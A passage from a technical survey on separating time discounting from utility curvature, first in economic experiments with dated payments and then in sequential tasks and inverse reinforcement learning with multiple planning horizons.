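If the questioner offered only the top and bottom rows, both agents would take the $16. Given the whole menu, A still takes the $16, but B chooses $9.60 today and $8 next year. If the most the agent can have today is then lowered from $16 to $11, and the $20 stays the same, A moves everything to next year and B chooses $4.40 today and $12 next year.

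That difference in responsiveness identifies the curvature. Let P be the number of dollars the agent gains later for each dollar it gives up today. An agent with a below 1 that can divide the money freely chooses payments x₀ and x₁ satisfying

ln(x₀/x₁) = −(ln P + ln D)/(1 − a)

The slope of this line as P varies gives a. Once a is known, the line's height gives D, and changing the dates gives the rest of the discount function.

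According to Cheung's survey, Andreoni and Sprenger offered 97 American students annual interest rates of up to 1,300%. They estimated a discount rate of 30.0% and a utility exponent of 0.92, which makes utility close to linear. The students put all the money on one date in 69.5% of choices (52.4% on the later date and 17.1% on the sooner one).

The model that Andreoni and Sprenger fitted can't produce these corner choices, which made up most of the behaviour they observed. Under u(x) = x^a with a below 1, marginal utility rises without limit as the amount on a date approaches zero, so the agent should always leave some money on each date. Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström, three of the four economists behind the Danish study, objected that the fitting method aimed at the average allocation, where hardly any choices lay. They refitted the same data with a method that accounts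 for the whole distribution and got an exponent of 1.36. Changing the estimator had therefore turned diminishing marginal utility into increasing marginal utility, which makes an agent avoid splitting money between dates.

Andreoni and colleagues conceded the technical point and proposed judging methods by how well they predict. In their own data, 88% of allocations were at a corner, and 35 of the 58 students never split a payment. Fitted to each student separately, the time-budget estimates predicted the chosen box 75% of the time. Estimates from joint elicitation were right 16% of the time, because the strong curvature inferred from the gambles implied splits that hardly anyone chose. The time-budget estimates also predicted 86% of choices between single-dated rewards, nearly as many as the 89% predicted by the joint-elicitation estimates, which had been fitted to those choices.

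The 16% is evidence against using curvature estimated from gambles. The 86% is only weak evidence that the discount rate is right, since any estimate with an accurate r/a will predict choices between single-dated rewards. The rate estimated from the time budgets was also imprecise, at 74% a year with a standard error of 39 percentage points. When nearly everyone puts the whole budget on one date, the answers mostly show where each person switches from one date to the other, as an ordinary choice list does.

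Simulations also show that the standard convex time budget experiment cannot reliably detect a small present bias, an extra drop in weight between today and every later date. In *Investigation of the Convex Time Budget Experiment by Parameter Recovery Simulation*, Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022) generated choices for 35,000 artificial agents with known parameters and then tried to recover those parameters from 42 allocations each. Their estimates of present bias were too imprecise within the range of values that earlier experiments had reported, and they advise against using the standard combination of task and model to look for a small bias.

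### Do gambles reveal the right utility?

The worry behind agent C is as old as the discounted utility model. Samuelson warned in his 1937 paper that utility over time might differ from other kinds of utility, as Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*.

One experiment seemed to confirm this directly. In "Risk preferences are not time preferences", Andreoni and Sprenger ran time budgets in which each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, and corner choices fell from 80.7% to 26.1%. But they drew the two payments in separate lotteries, so participants who split the money also spread their risk. Cheung repeated the experiment in two versions that prevented this diversification. The effect disappeared in one and shrank substantially in the other.

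A cleaner test has to measure the curvature of utility separately for gambles and for dated payments, with questions as alike as possible. Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this in 2013 with 52 French students. They found clear curvature in the gambles, while the time data were consistent with linear utility. But the two tasks weren't quite parallel, because the gambles were matched with a guaranteed sum and the payment streams with a sum paid on only one date.

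Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference*, removed that difference by turning a standard gambling task into a choice between dated payments. In the gambling task, 122 Sydney students chose between a safe lottery that paid $17 or $20 and a risky one that paid $1 or $38 (in Australian dollars). The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. In the time task, the safe option paid both $17 in one week and $20 at a later date, and the risky one became $1 and $38 on the same two dates. The gap between the dates fell from 27 weeks to zero.

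Choosing the second bundle means giving up $16 early to gain $18 late. Another of Cheung's lists offered a choice between $33 early with $2 late and the same $17 early with $20 late, so the patient option again gives up $16 to gain $18. A student with linear utility should therefore switch at the same row in both lists. A student with curved utility should favour the balanced $17 and $20 in both, although it is the impatient option in the first list and the patient option in the second. Comparing the two switch points measures curvature without using gambles.

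Students favoured the balanced bundle only slightly, and their switch point moved by an average of 0.5 rows out of ten. In the gambles, the same students made 2.1 more safe choices than linear utility predicts. The fitted utility exponents were 0.98 over time and 0.45 in gambles, and the two measures were uncorrelated across individuals. Correcting the discount rate with the curvature measured over time lowered it from 63.9% to 62.6%. Assuming the same utility function for gambles and dated payments lowered it to 6.5%. The lowest interest rate in the experiment was 25%, so people who discounted at 6.5% would have waited far more often than these students did. Individual estimates that used the gambles predicted 68% of the students' dated choices, compared with 84% for estimates that assumed linear utility and were fitted to the same list of dated choices.

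For modest sums of money, then, the correction from gambles appears to be much too large. Utility over time may not be as straight as an exponent of 0.98 suggests, since saving and other spending can both make it look straighter, as the hard cases below show. Cheung's survey also defends collecting the gambles. Joint elicitation includes the ordinary list of dated choices, so researchers can report the discount rate with and without the correction.

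### Making utility cancel

Attema and colleagues' direct method avoids measuring utility by keeping the size of the payment constant and varying only the weeks in which it arrives. For example, they ask whether the agent would rather have an extra €20 in each of weeks 1 to 24 or in each of weeks 25 to 52.

Suppose the agent gives week 1 a weight of d₁, week 2 a weight of d₂, and so on. If utilities add up across weeks, the first option is worth u(20) × (d₁ + … + d₂₄) and the second is worth u(20) × (d₂₅ + … + d₅₂). An agent that is indifferent between them gives the two blocks of weeks equal total weight, whatever the value of u(20). The same holds if the agent receives some smaller payment in all the other weeks, because both options then include that smaller payment for the whole year, and the difference between u(20) and the utility of the smaller payment multiplies the total weight of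 each block.

The questioner first finds the week that splits the year into two blocks of equal weight. The next two questions split each of those blocks in the same way. Each answer adds a point to the curve of accumulated weight, and the curve's slope at any week is that week's weight. Attema and colleagues used five such questions. Among the 97 Dutch students whose answers they analysed, the first eighth of the year's total weight took up 5.6 weeks on average and the last eighth 7.5, so a week late in the year counted about three-quarters as much as one at the start.

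They estimated an annual discount rate of 35%. They then estimated it again for the same students using 7 questions about single-dated rewards and 20 gambles, allowing for distorted probabilities, and also got 35%. This is the best evidence on the other side of the dispute over gambles. If utility over time were nearly linear, correcting with gambles should have made the second estimate much lower than the first. But a broader index of impatience was significantly higher under the gamble-based method, whereas an overcorrection would have lowered it.

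The direct method gives a weak signal over short periods. With a one-year window, agent A's halfway point is 22.7 weeks and agent B's is 24.3. Moving the answer by one week changes the implied r by about 0.15, and the experiment worked in whole weeks. The median student's halfway point was 25.5 weeks, meaning the student switched somewhere between 25 and 26, which only places r between 0 and 0.15. Whether the discount rate seemed to fall with delay depended on how Attema and colleagues rounded the half-weeks. A longer window would make the signal much stronger. Over five years, the halfway points of A and B would be 63 and 91 weeks.

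Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout found another way to cancel utility, by varying the chance of a fixed prize. Suppose the agent can have a 50% chance of $200 today or a better chance, p, of $200 in a year. Under expected utility, the agent is indifferent when

0.5 × u(200) = D × p × u(200), so D = 0.5/p

Agent A wants an 83% chance next year, and agent B wants 65%. According to Cheung's survey, Laury and her colleagues asked 103 American students to choose between a 50% chance of $200 in three weeks and a 50% to 64.7% chance of it nine weeks later. The estimated annual discount rate was 12.2%. Joint elicitation with the same students gave 14.1%, and assuming linear utility gave 55.5%.

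The close match with joint elicitation doesn't prove that either method is right, because both could be wrong, as agent C shows. Suppose C first converts each lottery to the sure sum it finds equally good, then discounts that sum. With an exponent of 0.5, a chance p of $200 is worth p² × $200, so C is indifferent when 0.25 = 0.6 × p², and answers 65%. The questioner concludes that D is 0.775, the same mistake as before. Distorted probabilities bring back the ambiguity that utility caused. If the agent gives a chance p the weight p^c, the questioner can learn only r/c from its answers.

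The task was also hard to read. The rows of the list differed by as little as a tenth of a percentage point, and a third of the students switched as soon as the later chance rose from 50% to 50.1%. They may have been very patient, or they may just as well have noticed only that the chance was going up. In 2011, Kan Takeuchi tried a related design, matching the delay and the probability that made the same pair of payments equally attractive. This cancels utility in theory, but it gave an implausible average discount rate of 726% a year for the participants whose answers fitted the model.

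### Saving, borrowing and other spending

All these calculations assume that the agent spends money on the day it arrives. Suppose the agent can borrow and save at 20% a year. However impatient it is, it should take $100 next year over $60 today, because it can borrow $83 against the later payment and spend that now. Its answers reveal the interest rate it faces, and correcting that rate for curvature would give a lower number that measures neither the interest rate nor the agent's discount rate.

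Mixed profiles fail in a different way, because the agent can save. Agent B chose $50 today and $50 in a year over $100 today, but it could also take the $100 and set half aside for a year. If B thinks of this, it takes the $100 and looks like A. In a time budget, an agent that can move money freely puts everything on whichever date is worth more at the market rate, so its utility looks linear. The direct method fails too, because an agent that saves and borrows at 5% a year would give a halfway point of 25.7 weeks however impatient it was. Cheung notes that the assumption of immediate spending is especially strong for this method, as it has to hold for every weekly payment.

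In experiments, only a minority of people seem to behave like this. Andreoni and colleagues cite evidence that participants' answers still varied widely, and did not settle at borrowing and lending rates, after experimenters had explained the arbitrage argument to them. In Cheung's experiment, every interest rate was at least 25%, so anyone with access to ordinary credit should always have waited, but only 15 of the 122 students did. Inconvenience can also look like a preference, so Cheung paid each student's $10 attendance fee as two $5 cheques, one on each date, so that students couldn't save a trip to the bank by choosing to receive all their money on one date.

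The more thorough remedy is to ask about something that people can't store or borrow, such as effort, because they experience an hour of tedious work on the day they do it. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger in which participants allocated effort between dates with a convex time budget. This method shows the questioner how the agent discounts effort, but applying the result to money requires a further assumption.

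Other spending complicates these questions even when the agent saves nothing. If the agent already spends w on each date, a payment x adds only u(w + x) − u(w), which is nearly proportional to x when x is small next to w. Suppose agent B already spends $100 on each date. The $100 today now gives a total of √200 + 0.775 × √100 = 21.9, and the split gives √150 + 0.775 × √150 = 21.7. B takes the $100, although neither its patience nor its exponent has changed. In a time budget running from $19 today to $20 in a year, B would put everything on today, whereas with no other spending it would choose $11.40 today and $8 in a year. An agent with strongly curved utility can therefore make corner choices if it adds the payment to what it was going to spend anyway.

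The discount rate from joint elicitation also depends on how much other spending is assumed. With an exponent of 0.26, multiplying r/a by a would reduce the Danish rate from 25.2% to 6%. If each payment is added to about 120 kroner of spending that day, the same exponent gives about 10%, the figure Andersen and colleagues report. The assumed spending is small beside payments of 3,000 kroner or more, but it raises the estimate by four percentage points.

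Cheung reasonably objects to explaining away near-linear utility this way. If students added their payments to the rest of their spending, their choices between small gambles should also have implied nearly linear utility, but they didn't. It isn't obvious why people would consider their other money when choosing between payment dates but not when choosing between gambles.

### When one period affects the next

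Every formula so far adds up the utilities of separate dates. A choice between two coin tosses can test whether people do the same. In the first, heads brings $100 today and another $100 in a year, and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings $100 today and tails brings $100 in a year. An agent that adds up utilities is indifferent between them, because each payment has a 50% chance in both. In an experiment on gambles over streams of income, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that participants disliked gambles like the first, where good outcomes on both dates come together and so do bad ones. They concluded that simple addition doesn't represent people's preferences over time.

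This finding suggests that an agent like C might add up its discounted utilities as A does and then, when it faces a gamble, judge each possible total by its square root. Taking a square root never changes which of two certain totals is larger, so the agent makes all of A's choices between certain payments, including mixed profiles, but in gambles it behaves as if its exponent were 0.5. Aversion of this kind would distort the results of joint elicitation and the lottery-probability method, but would not affect methods that use only certain payments.

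Those methods fail when a payment on one date changes what a payment on another is worth. For example, a twentieth weekly bonus may please less than the first did. Attema and colleagues checked for this in their experiment. They first found the weeks that divide the year's weight into quarters, then asked students for the week that splits the middle two quarters into equal weights. If weeks don't affect each other, this week should match the halfway point from the first question. The difference was statistically significant across the group but small. Of the 97 students, 54 matched exactly and 80 came within a week. A second check compared the first quarter with the last and found no significant difference.

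The choice of model can affect the estimates more than such small deviations suggest. Cheung also fitted a model in which utility depends on the running total of payments received so far, so a later payment counts for the utility it adds. This model fitted the students' choices better than the standard model did. It gave an estimated discount rate of 50.4% instead of 62.6%, and noticeably more curved utility.

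Sun's procedure can work without the additive assumption, because it records which bundles an agent finds equally good without choosing a formula in advance. In the experiment, the median estimates showed positive discounting and curved utility, consistent with the standard model. Agents also liked receiving everything on the sooner date more than smooth preferences would predict, as if any wait carried a fixed penalty. The procedure needs more questions when the questioner assumes less, and without a model that separates D from u, there may be no single discount rate to find.

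| Question type | Holds fixed | Varies | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-dated rewards plus gambles | One date per dated reward; no delay in the gambles | Later amount and delay; odds or prizes in the gambles | The same utility for waiting and gambling; a known treatment of probability; spending on arrival |
| Choices between mixed profiles | Payments in each bundle (Cheung), or one bundle and the proportions of the other (Sun) | Gap between the dates (Cheung), or size of the second bundle (Sun) | Utilities that add up across dates, if the aim is a discount factor; spending on arrival |
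| Convex time budget | Amount available if the agent takes everything later | Return on waiting, and the dates | Smooth, curved utility that adds up across dates; enough split choices to measure the curvature; spending on arrival |
| Direct method | Size of each payment | Weeks in which the payments arrive | Utilities that add up across weeks; the same utility function every week; spending of every payment on arrival |
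| Lottery-probability method | Prize | Date of the prize and the chance of winning it | Expected utility; the same utility for waiting and gambling; spending on arrival |

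## Tasks and environments that separate planning horizon from reward

A dated payment arrives whether or not the recipient acts, but in a sequential task the agent must act to reach a reward. The task's designer therefore chooses how far away each reward is, what penalties the agent incurs on the way, and which futures each action makes possible. These choices give a questioner new ways to separate the discount factor γ from the reward, but also new ways to confuse the two.

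### A near reward and a far one

Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a maze. The left path leads to a small reward, and the right path leads to a large one that lies g steps further away. These rewards are utilities, so they already include any curvature. An exponential discounter is indifferent when the small reward equals γ^g times the large one, which gives

g = ln(large/small) / (−ln γ)

The questioner can find the gap g by moving the large reward back one step at a time until the agent turns left for the small one. But g depends on two unknowns, the discount factor γ and how much the agent values the large reward relative to the small one. A gap of 7 steps fits an agent with γ = 0.8 who values the large reward 4.8 times as much as the small one, but it equally fits an agent with γ = 0.95 who values it only 1.4 times as much. These two agents make the same choices wherever the questioner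 places the two rewards.

A gamble can measure how much the agent values the large reward relative to the small one. The questioner places both rewards at the same distance but delivers the large one only with probability p. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.5, the large reward is worth twice the small one. If the agent is also indifferent when the large reward is certain but arrives 7 steps after the small one, then γ^7 = 0.5, so γ = 0.5^(1/7) = 0.906. In general, γ = p^(1/g), where g is the gap in steps. Small errors in p have little effect on γ here, since an answer of 0.45 would give γ = 0.892 and 0.55 would give 0.918.

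This calculation assumes that gambles reveal the right utility, which is open to doubt. A questioner who distrusts gambles can use a mixed profile instead. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the large reward at some step and the small reward at both that step and the next. Then large/small = 1 + γ. If the agent is also indifferent between the small reward and the large reward 7 steps later, then 1 + γ = γ^(−7), so γ ≈ 0.91.

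Both calculations assume that the agent loses only time on the way. If the agent believes that the reward has a 5% chance of disappearing at each extra step, the 0.906 is the product of γ and 0.95, so γ is 0.953.

A penalty on each step can also make an agent's planning horizon look shorter than it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with a small reward of 2, a large reward of 20, and a penalty of 2 for every step before arrival. An agent with γ = 0.9 should give up the large reward once it is six or more steps further away than the small one. Without the penalty, the agent would accept a gap of up to 21 steps. An analyst who knew the two rewards but overlooked the penalty would infer from the switch at six steps that γ is between 0.63 and 0.68.

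### Moving both rewards by the same amount

The formula for g assumes exponential discounting. The questioner can check that assumption by moving both rewards nearer or further away while keeping the gap between them fixed. Offered a reward of 50 at step 1 or 100 at step 4, an exponential agent with γ = 0.7, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and an agent with three-step lookahead all take the 50. The table shows what the two rewards are worth to each agent at three distances, with the 50 first in each pair.

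| Steps at which the 50 and the 100 arrive | Exponential, γ = 0.7 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Three-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 50 and 34 | 50 and 25 | 50 and 100 |
| 1 and 4 | 35 and 24 | 25 and 20 | 50 and 0 |
| 6 and 9 | 5.9 and 4.0 | 7.1 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

If both rewards are moved five steps later, only the hyperbolic agent switches to the 100. The lookahead agent is indifferent because both rewards are beyond its horizon. If both rewards are instead moved one step nearer than at first, only the lookahead agent switches, because the 100 is now within its horizon.

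Postponing both options by five steps tests whether an agent discounts exponentially, even if we don't know how much it values either reward. The delay multiplies both values by γ^5 for an exponential agent, so its ranking of the options stays the same. A reversal is therefore evidence against exponential discounting.

If discounting is hyperbolic, we can also use the location of the switch to estimate k. With these rewards, the agent is indifferent when the 50 is two steps away. If the delay between the rewards grows from three steps to five, the agent is indifferent when the 50 is four steps away. From these two points we can recover both k = 1 and that one reward is worth twice the other, but only if discounting has the exact form D(t) = 1/(1+kt).

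Noise makes the outward shift less useful than the table suggests, because distant rewards are worth little to any of the agents. With β = 10 and the utility of the 100 set to 1, the exponential agent takes the postponed 50 in 55% of cases and the hyperbolic agent in 43%. Starting from even odds, a questioner would need about 110 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. If both rewards were ten times as large, about two answers would be enough. The inward shift is useful even without larger rewards. After a shift of one step inward, the lookahead agent takes the 50 less than 1% of the time, while the exponential and hyperbolic agents take it 83% and 92% of the time.

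Changing the size of the far reward also helps identify an agent with limited lookahead. Raising the reward at step 4 from 100 to 1,000 makes the exponential and hyperbolic agents switch to it, but doesn't change the choice of an agent whose planning window ends before step 4. The test is less clear-cut for planners with a learned estimate of what lies beyond their window.

To delay both rewards by five steps, a maze designer has to add the empty steps after the agent commits to a choice, for instance as two corridors with no way across. Steps added before the fork leave the rewards as close as ever when the agent chooses. If the corridors connect halfway, a naïve hyperbolic agent may set out for the 100 and then turn aside for the 50. That reversal is informative too, but a questioner who records only the final destination will miss it.

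### Same reward now, different future

Moving a distant reward changes the agent's future without changing what it gets now. An exclusion restriction applies the same idea to behaviour observed outside experiments, by assuming that some action gives the same immediate reward in two states but leads to different futures. If the agent takes the action more often in one state, the difference must come from caring about the future. Economists have long used this argument informally, and Abbring and Daljord work out how much it can establish.

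Suppose a player can either play on or reset, and resetting returns it to the start for no reward. Playing on gives the same reward in a red room and a blue room. Playing on from the red room leads to a good room, where the player resets only 5% of the time, while playing on from the blue room leads to a poor room, where it resets half the time. We observe the player playing on 86.3% of the time in the red room and 50% in the blue room.

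Under the logit rule, in units that make β equal to 1, being free to choose in a room is worth −ln(probability of resetting) more than having to reset there. This difference is 3.00 in the good room and 0.69 in the poor one. Resetting is worth the same in every room because it always leads to the same place, so the red room's future is worth 2.30 more than the blue room's. The log-odds of playing on are 1.84 in the red room and 0 in the blue one. Subtracting one from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves 1.84 = γ × 2.30, so γ = 0.8.

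Most environments have no reset, and then the calculation has to follow the agent further into the future. Call the action of interest d and choose a reference action, written 0, whose reward is the same in every state. Let L(i) be the log-odds of choosing d over the reference action in state i. For two states i₁ and i₂ in which d gives the same immediate reward, Abbring and Daljord's condition is

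L(i₁) − L(i₂) = γΔ(m + γQm + γ²Q²m + …)

Here m lists −ln π(0|j) for every state j, as in the two rooms above. Q contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes the reference action, so Qm is the average of m one step later, Q²m the average two steps later, and so on. Δ measures how much more d changes the next state, relative to the reference action, at i₁ than at i₂. An observer can estimate L, m, Q and Δ from behaviour, so γ is the only unknown. For any γ that solves the equation, exactly one set of rewards explains the behaviour under this restriction, so the restriction provides no further information about γ.

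This improves on the earlier result that a suitable reward exists for any discount factor, but the equation may have more than one solution. Abbring and Daljord give a three-state example in which the log-odds differ by 0.04. As γ rises from 0, the predicted difference rises to about 0.07 and then falls, equalling 0.04 at both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95. Both values fit because an agent with γ = 0.34 gives little weight to a large difference between futures, while an agent with γ = 0.95 gives a lot of weight to a much smaller one. The difference is smaller at γ = 0.95 because good and bad luck over the next few steps largely evens out in the long run.

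The equation has only finitely many solutions below any fixed bound less than 1. Its right-hand side is a power series in γ, and a nonconstant power series can equal a given number only at isolated points. The proof requires either that the agent behave differently in the two states or that their futures differ as measured by Δm, the leading term of the series.

### Building tasks with one solution

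A task designer can choose transitions that limit γ to at most one solution, rather than just a finite number. One way is to include a reset button, a reference action that wipes out the consequences of the previous choice. Every term after the first then disappears, so the equation is linear in γ and has at most one solution. If the consequences take up to three reference actions to wear off, there can be up to three solutions.

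Another way is to ensure that the predicted difference always rises with γ. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a simplified model of work experience. At each step, a woman works or stays at home. Working moves a novice or learner up one level with probability 0.75, and staying at home moves anyone above novice down one level with probability 0.5. The reward for working is −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers. With γ = 0.8, novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%, although both get the same immediate reward. Learners have more reason to work because they are one level away from the better reward and could lose experience by staying at home. The log-odds of working differ by 0.49 between the two groups. The predicted difference rises steadily from about 0.2 at γ = 0.5 to 0.75 at γ = 0.95, so only γ = 0.8 fits.

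A known final round also helps, because the agent has no future to consider there and its choices reveal the immediate rewards. If those rewards were the same one round earlier, any change in behaviour between the two rounds comes from γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that at most one discount factor can fit a comparison of the last two rounds, but more than one can fit a comparison of the last round with one several rounds earlier. The method assumes that the agent's tastes stay the same as the end approaches, which is doubtful for a tired participant.

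No design can separate an agent's discount rate from its utility if the agent's choices have no lasting consequences. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with firms that enter and leave a market. If entry and exit are free, a firm can decide each period based on that period's profit alone, so we can't infer how patient it is, even from a perfect record of its decisions.

### Whether the restriction is believable

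In a designed task, the questioner can at least make the material payoffs identical in the two states, but an analyst using observational data has to argue that the payoffs are identical. Abbring and Daljord describe research on American patients who paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then the full price until it reached $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only at the $2,510 threshold, while a patient who looks ahead would start earlier. The restriction is that a prescription benefits a patient equally at two levels of spending below the threshold. But patients who have already spent more may be sicker, in which case the next prescription could help them more.

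In another example, petrol station customers buy more often as they approach the number of points that earns a gift. If the points don't affect the immediate benefit of filling the tank, this increase shows how customers discount the gift. But customers who enjoy getting close to a goal would also buy more often as they approached it.

Data can expose some false restrictions. If no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Often, though, a false restriction leads to a plausible discount factor, and the error can't be detected from the choices.

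Using several restrictions helps because the true γ must satisfy all of them. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one condition allows 0.17 and 0.90 and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, which leaves only 0.90. But when they changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimals, the two conditions no longer had a solution in common. An estimate that allowed for sampling error accepted every value from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. Averaging the two ranges to report a single number would give a value outside both.

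### Present bias needs a second restriction

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting models present bias by giving the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of bδ, bδ², bδ³ and so on, where b is a present-bias factor (economists write β) and δ is the long-run discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; made public in 2025) extends the exclusion argument to agents who discount this way, provided they foresee their own future bias.

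Identifying both b and δ requires at least two restrictions, and at least one must concern a round before the next-to-last. In the next-to-last round, the agent weighs the final round by bδ, so any number of restrictions there can determine only the product. In an earlier round, the agent also compares one future round with another and expects its later self to be biased, so restrictions there can separate b from δ. With three rounds and suitable restrictions, b and δ each have a unique value.

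In longer problems, each restriction gives a polynomial equation in b and δ. If the two equations share no common factor, the number of solutions is at most the product of their degrees. For example, restrictions two and three rounds before the end allow up to six pairs of values. In a problem with no final round, the limit is the square of the number of states. The same reasoning sharpens the earlier result for exponential agents, whose discount factor can take at most as many values as there are states.

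Parameters can be hard to estimate even when the solution is unique. Abbring and colleagues report that the product bδ can be estimated precisely while b and δ separately are not, because the two parameters are nearly interchangeable in the equations. They found this even in a simulated three-round problem whose solution they knew to be unique.

An agent with b = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 and another with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.83 both give the next step a weight of about 0.665, so both want about 50% more reward to wait from now until then. If the same one-step wait begins five steps from now, the first agent wants 5% more and the second wants 20% more. Postponing both rewards therefore separates these agents, which a restriction in the next-to-last round could not do. Abbring and colleagues similarly suggest building the method around preference reversals, because these define present bias, or around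 an agent's willingness to restrict its own future choices.

A study of margarine purchases shows how odd the estimates can look. It assumes that the prices of rival brands do not affect the immediate benefit of buying a given brand. Those prices do matter to a shopper who expects to become loyal to whatever she buys. With exponential discounting, the estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means the households give almost no weight to next month. A more natural reading is that people don't plan their future loyalties when they buy margarine, so this number should not be used to predict how they save.

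### Watching agents with different horizons

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can generally determine a reward up to a constant by watching agents who share that reward but act under two different, known discount factors. The observer can do the same by watching one agent in two sufficiently different environments.

To see why, take two workers who face the earlier choice between unskilled work and studying to become skilled. Set the reward for unskilled work to 0 and write "study" and "skill" for the two unknown rewards, again in units that make β equal to 1. The logit rule then gives

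log-odds of studying = study + [γ/(1 − γ)] × (skill + ln π(work))

where π(work) is the probability that an unskilled worker works. The last term appears because a worker who stays unskilled keeps the option of studying later.

Suppose that a worker with γ = 0.5 studies 22% of the time and a worker with γ = 0.8 studies 66% of the time. Putting these numbers into the equation gives study + skill = −1 for the first worker and study + 4 × skill = 5 for the second. Infinitely many pairs of rewards satisfy either equation alone, but only a reward of 2 for skilled work and −3 for studying satisfies both.

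Suppose the observer doesn't know the discount factors and guesses 0.3 and 0.6. The equations still have a solution, with a reward of 3.2 for skilled work and −2.5 for studying, and these rewards reproduce both workers' behaviour exactly. Cao and colleagues' result depends on knowing the discount factors, and the observer can't tell from two agents' behaviour that the guess was wrong.

### When the discount factors are unknown

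Yao and colleagues study this harder problem. They assume that K experts share one reward function but each has its own unknown discount factor. The reward depends only on the state that an action leads to. For a proposed set of discount factors, the experts' choices in an environment with S states and A actions give K × A × S linear equations. The (K + 1) × S unknowns are the S rewards and, for each expert, the long-run values of the S states.

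Their rank condition tests whether such a system has a solution. The rank of a system is the number of its equations that are independent. If adding the observed choices to the matrix of coefficients raises its rank, the equations contradict each other, and no reward explains all the experts at the proposed discount factors. If the rank stays the same and equals (K + 1) × S − 1, exactly one reward explains them, apart from a constant added everywhere. Discount factors that fail the test are wrong, but passing doesn't prove them right. The guess of 0.3 and 0.6 for the two workers passed and was still wrong.

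Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors should become easier to reject. Yao and colleagues checked this by trying discount factors at intervals of 0.01. In their toy environment, the agent chooses between a large reward that it can reach almost at once and two detours that pass through a smaller reward first. Every pair of distinct discount factors they tried passed the test when there were two experts, and each pair had its own reward function. Only the true values passed with three experts, both in this environment and in two grid worlds.

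Yao and colleagues took each reward that remained possible with two experts and used it to plan in 100 randomly altered versions of the environment with various discount factors. About 40% of these rewards had an error above 0.5, which means that planning with one of them would lose, on average, more than half of what the best plan could have earned.

Three agents are not always enough. In the example of the two workers above, a third worker would add one observed frequency but also one unknown discount factor, so the ambiguity remains however many workers we observe. Yao and colleagues' environments avoid this problem because rewards depend only on places, so a new action that leads to the same places in different proportions adds an equation but no new reward. This assumption is a strong exclusion restriction, and it would be false for a worker who finds studying dull whatever it leads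 to.

The test also assumes that the observer knows each expert's choice probabilities exactly. The algorithm that Yao and colleagues built for noisy experts has to accept approximate matches, and its estimates were less accurate. In the toy environment, the true discount factors were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the algorithm returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. It ranked the experts correctly there and in the other environments, but its estimates of their patience were poor. The middle expert, for example, halves the weight of a reward after one step, while the estimate implies that this takes about three and a half steps.

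Pooling data from several people also requires that they share a reward function. If one doctor takes patients off a ventilator sooner than another, Yao and colleagues' method attributes the difference to the doctors' planning horizons. But the difference could just as well come from how bad each doctor thinks a failed attempt is.

A questioner with only one agent can avoid that assumption by changing the agent's horizon directly. If a game continues after each step with probability q, and nothing follows its end, the agent acts as if its discount factor were qγ. In games with q at 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the worker with γ = 0.8 studies 66%, 35% and 15% of the time. These three frequencies determine γ and both rewards in principle, but a worker with γ = 0.6 and suitably different rewards would match all three to within one percentage point. Identification is therefore weak again, and the questioner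 would do better to add a comparison that fixes the reward separately.

### Choosing the environment

When the rewards are known, each choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one tests whether γ is above a threshold. If the later reward is worth twice the earlier one, an agent will wait one extra step for it if its γ is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.79 for a gap of three steps, 0.91 for seven and 0.95 for fourteen. A questioner can therefore start with a threshold near the middle of the plausible range for γ and adjust the gap after each answer.

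A single decision can also have more than one threshold. In Yao and colleagues' toy environment, the best route to the final reward of 10 is the quick one when γ is below 0.43, a detour through a reward of 6 when γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and a less reliable detour through a reward of 7 when γ is above 0.88. If the agent makes no errors and values the rewards as the designer intended, one choice therefore shows which of the three ranges contains its γ.

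*Discovering User Types* (2023), by Ankile, Ham and colleagues, maps which combinations of user traits, including the discount factor, lead to the same behaviour in a given environment. Yao and colleagues took their grid with a small and a large reward from this paper. The maps assume that the reward is known. A designer can use them to identify a useless task before anyone plays it, because an environment in which all plausible users behave alike reveals nothing about them.

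A computer can also search for a suitable task. *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (2019) adjusts the features of a game to make players' behaviour as informative as possible about their traits. It inferred attitudes to gains and losses, but not the discount factor γ. The same kind of search could target γ, but only if the designer lets γ vary among the simulated players.

Active IRL applies this idea to learning rewards. The learner chooses the environments or starting points in which it watches the agent, so that each demonstration narrows down the reward function as much as possible. Yao and colleagues note that IRL work often fixes the discount factor from knowledge of the field before learning the reward. If an active learner does the same, choosing its environments well will not protect it from a wrong discount factor.

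Suppose the true discount factor is 0.8 and the large reward is worth 4.8 times the small one, but the learner assumes γ = 0.9. It varies the gap between the rewards, finds that the agent is indifferent at 7 steps, and concludes that the large reward is worth 2.1 times the small one. Both pairs of values predict the same choice in every environment that offers one reward or the other, so further environments of this kind only make the learner more certain of a ratio that is less than half the true one.

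The learner could discover the mistake only if it treated γ as unknown and its set of possible environments included one that separates the two explanations. A gamble between the rewards at equal distance is enough here. The learner predicts indifference when the large reward has a 48% chance of appearing, but this agent would accept a 21% chance.

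## Scoring a question by what it should reveal about the discount rate

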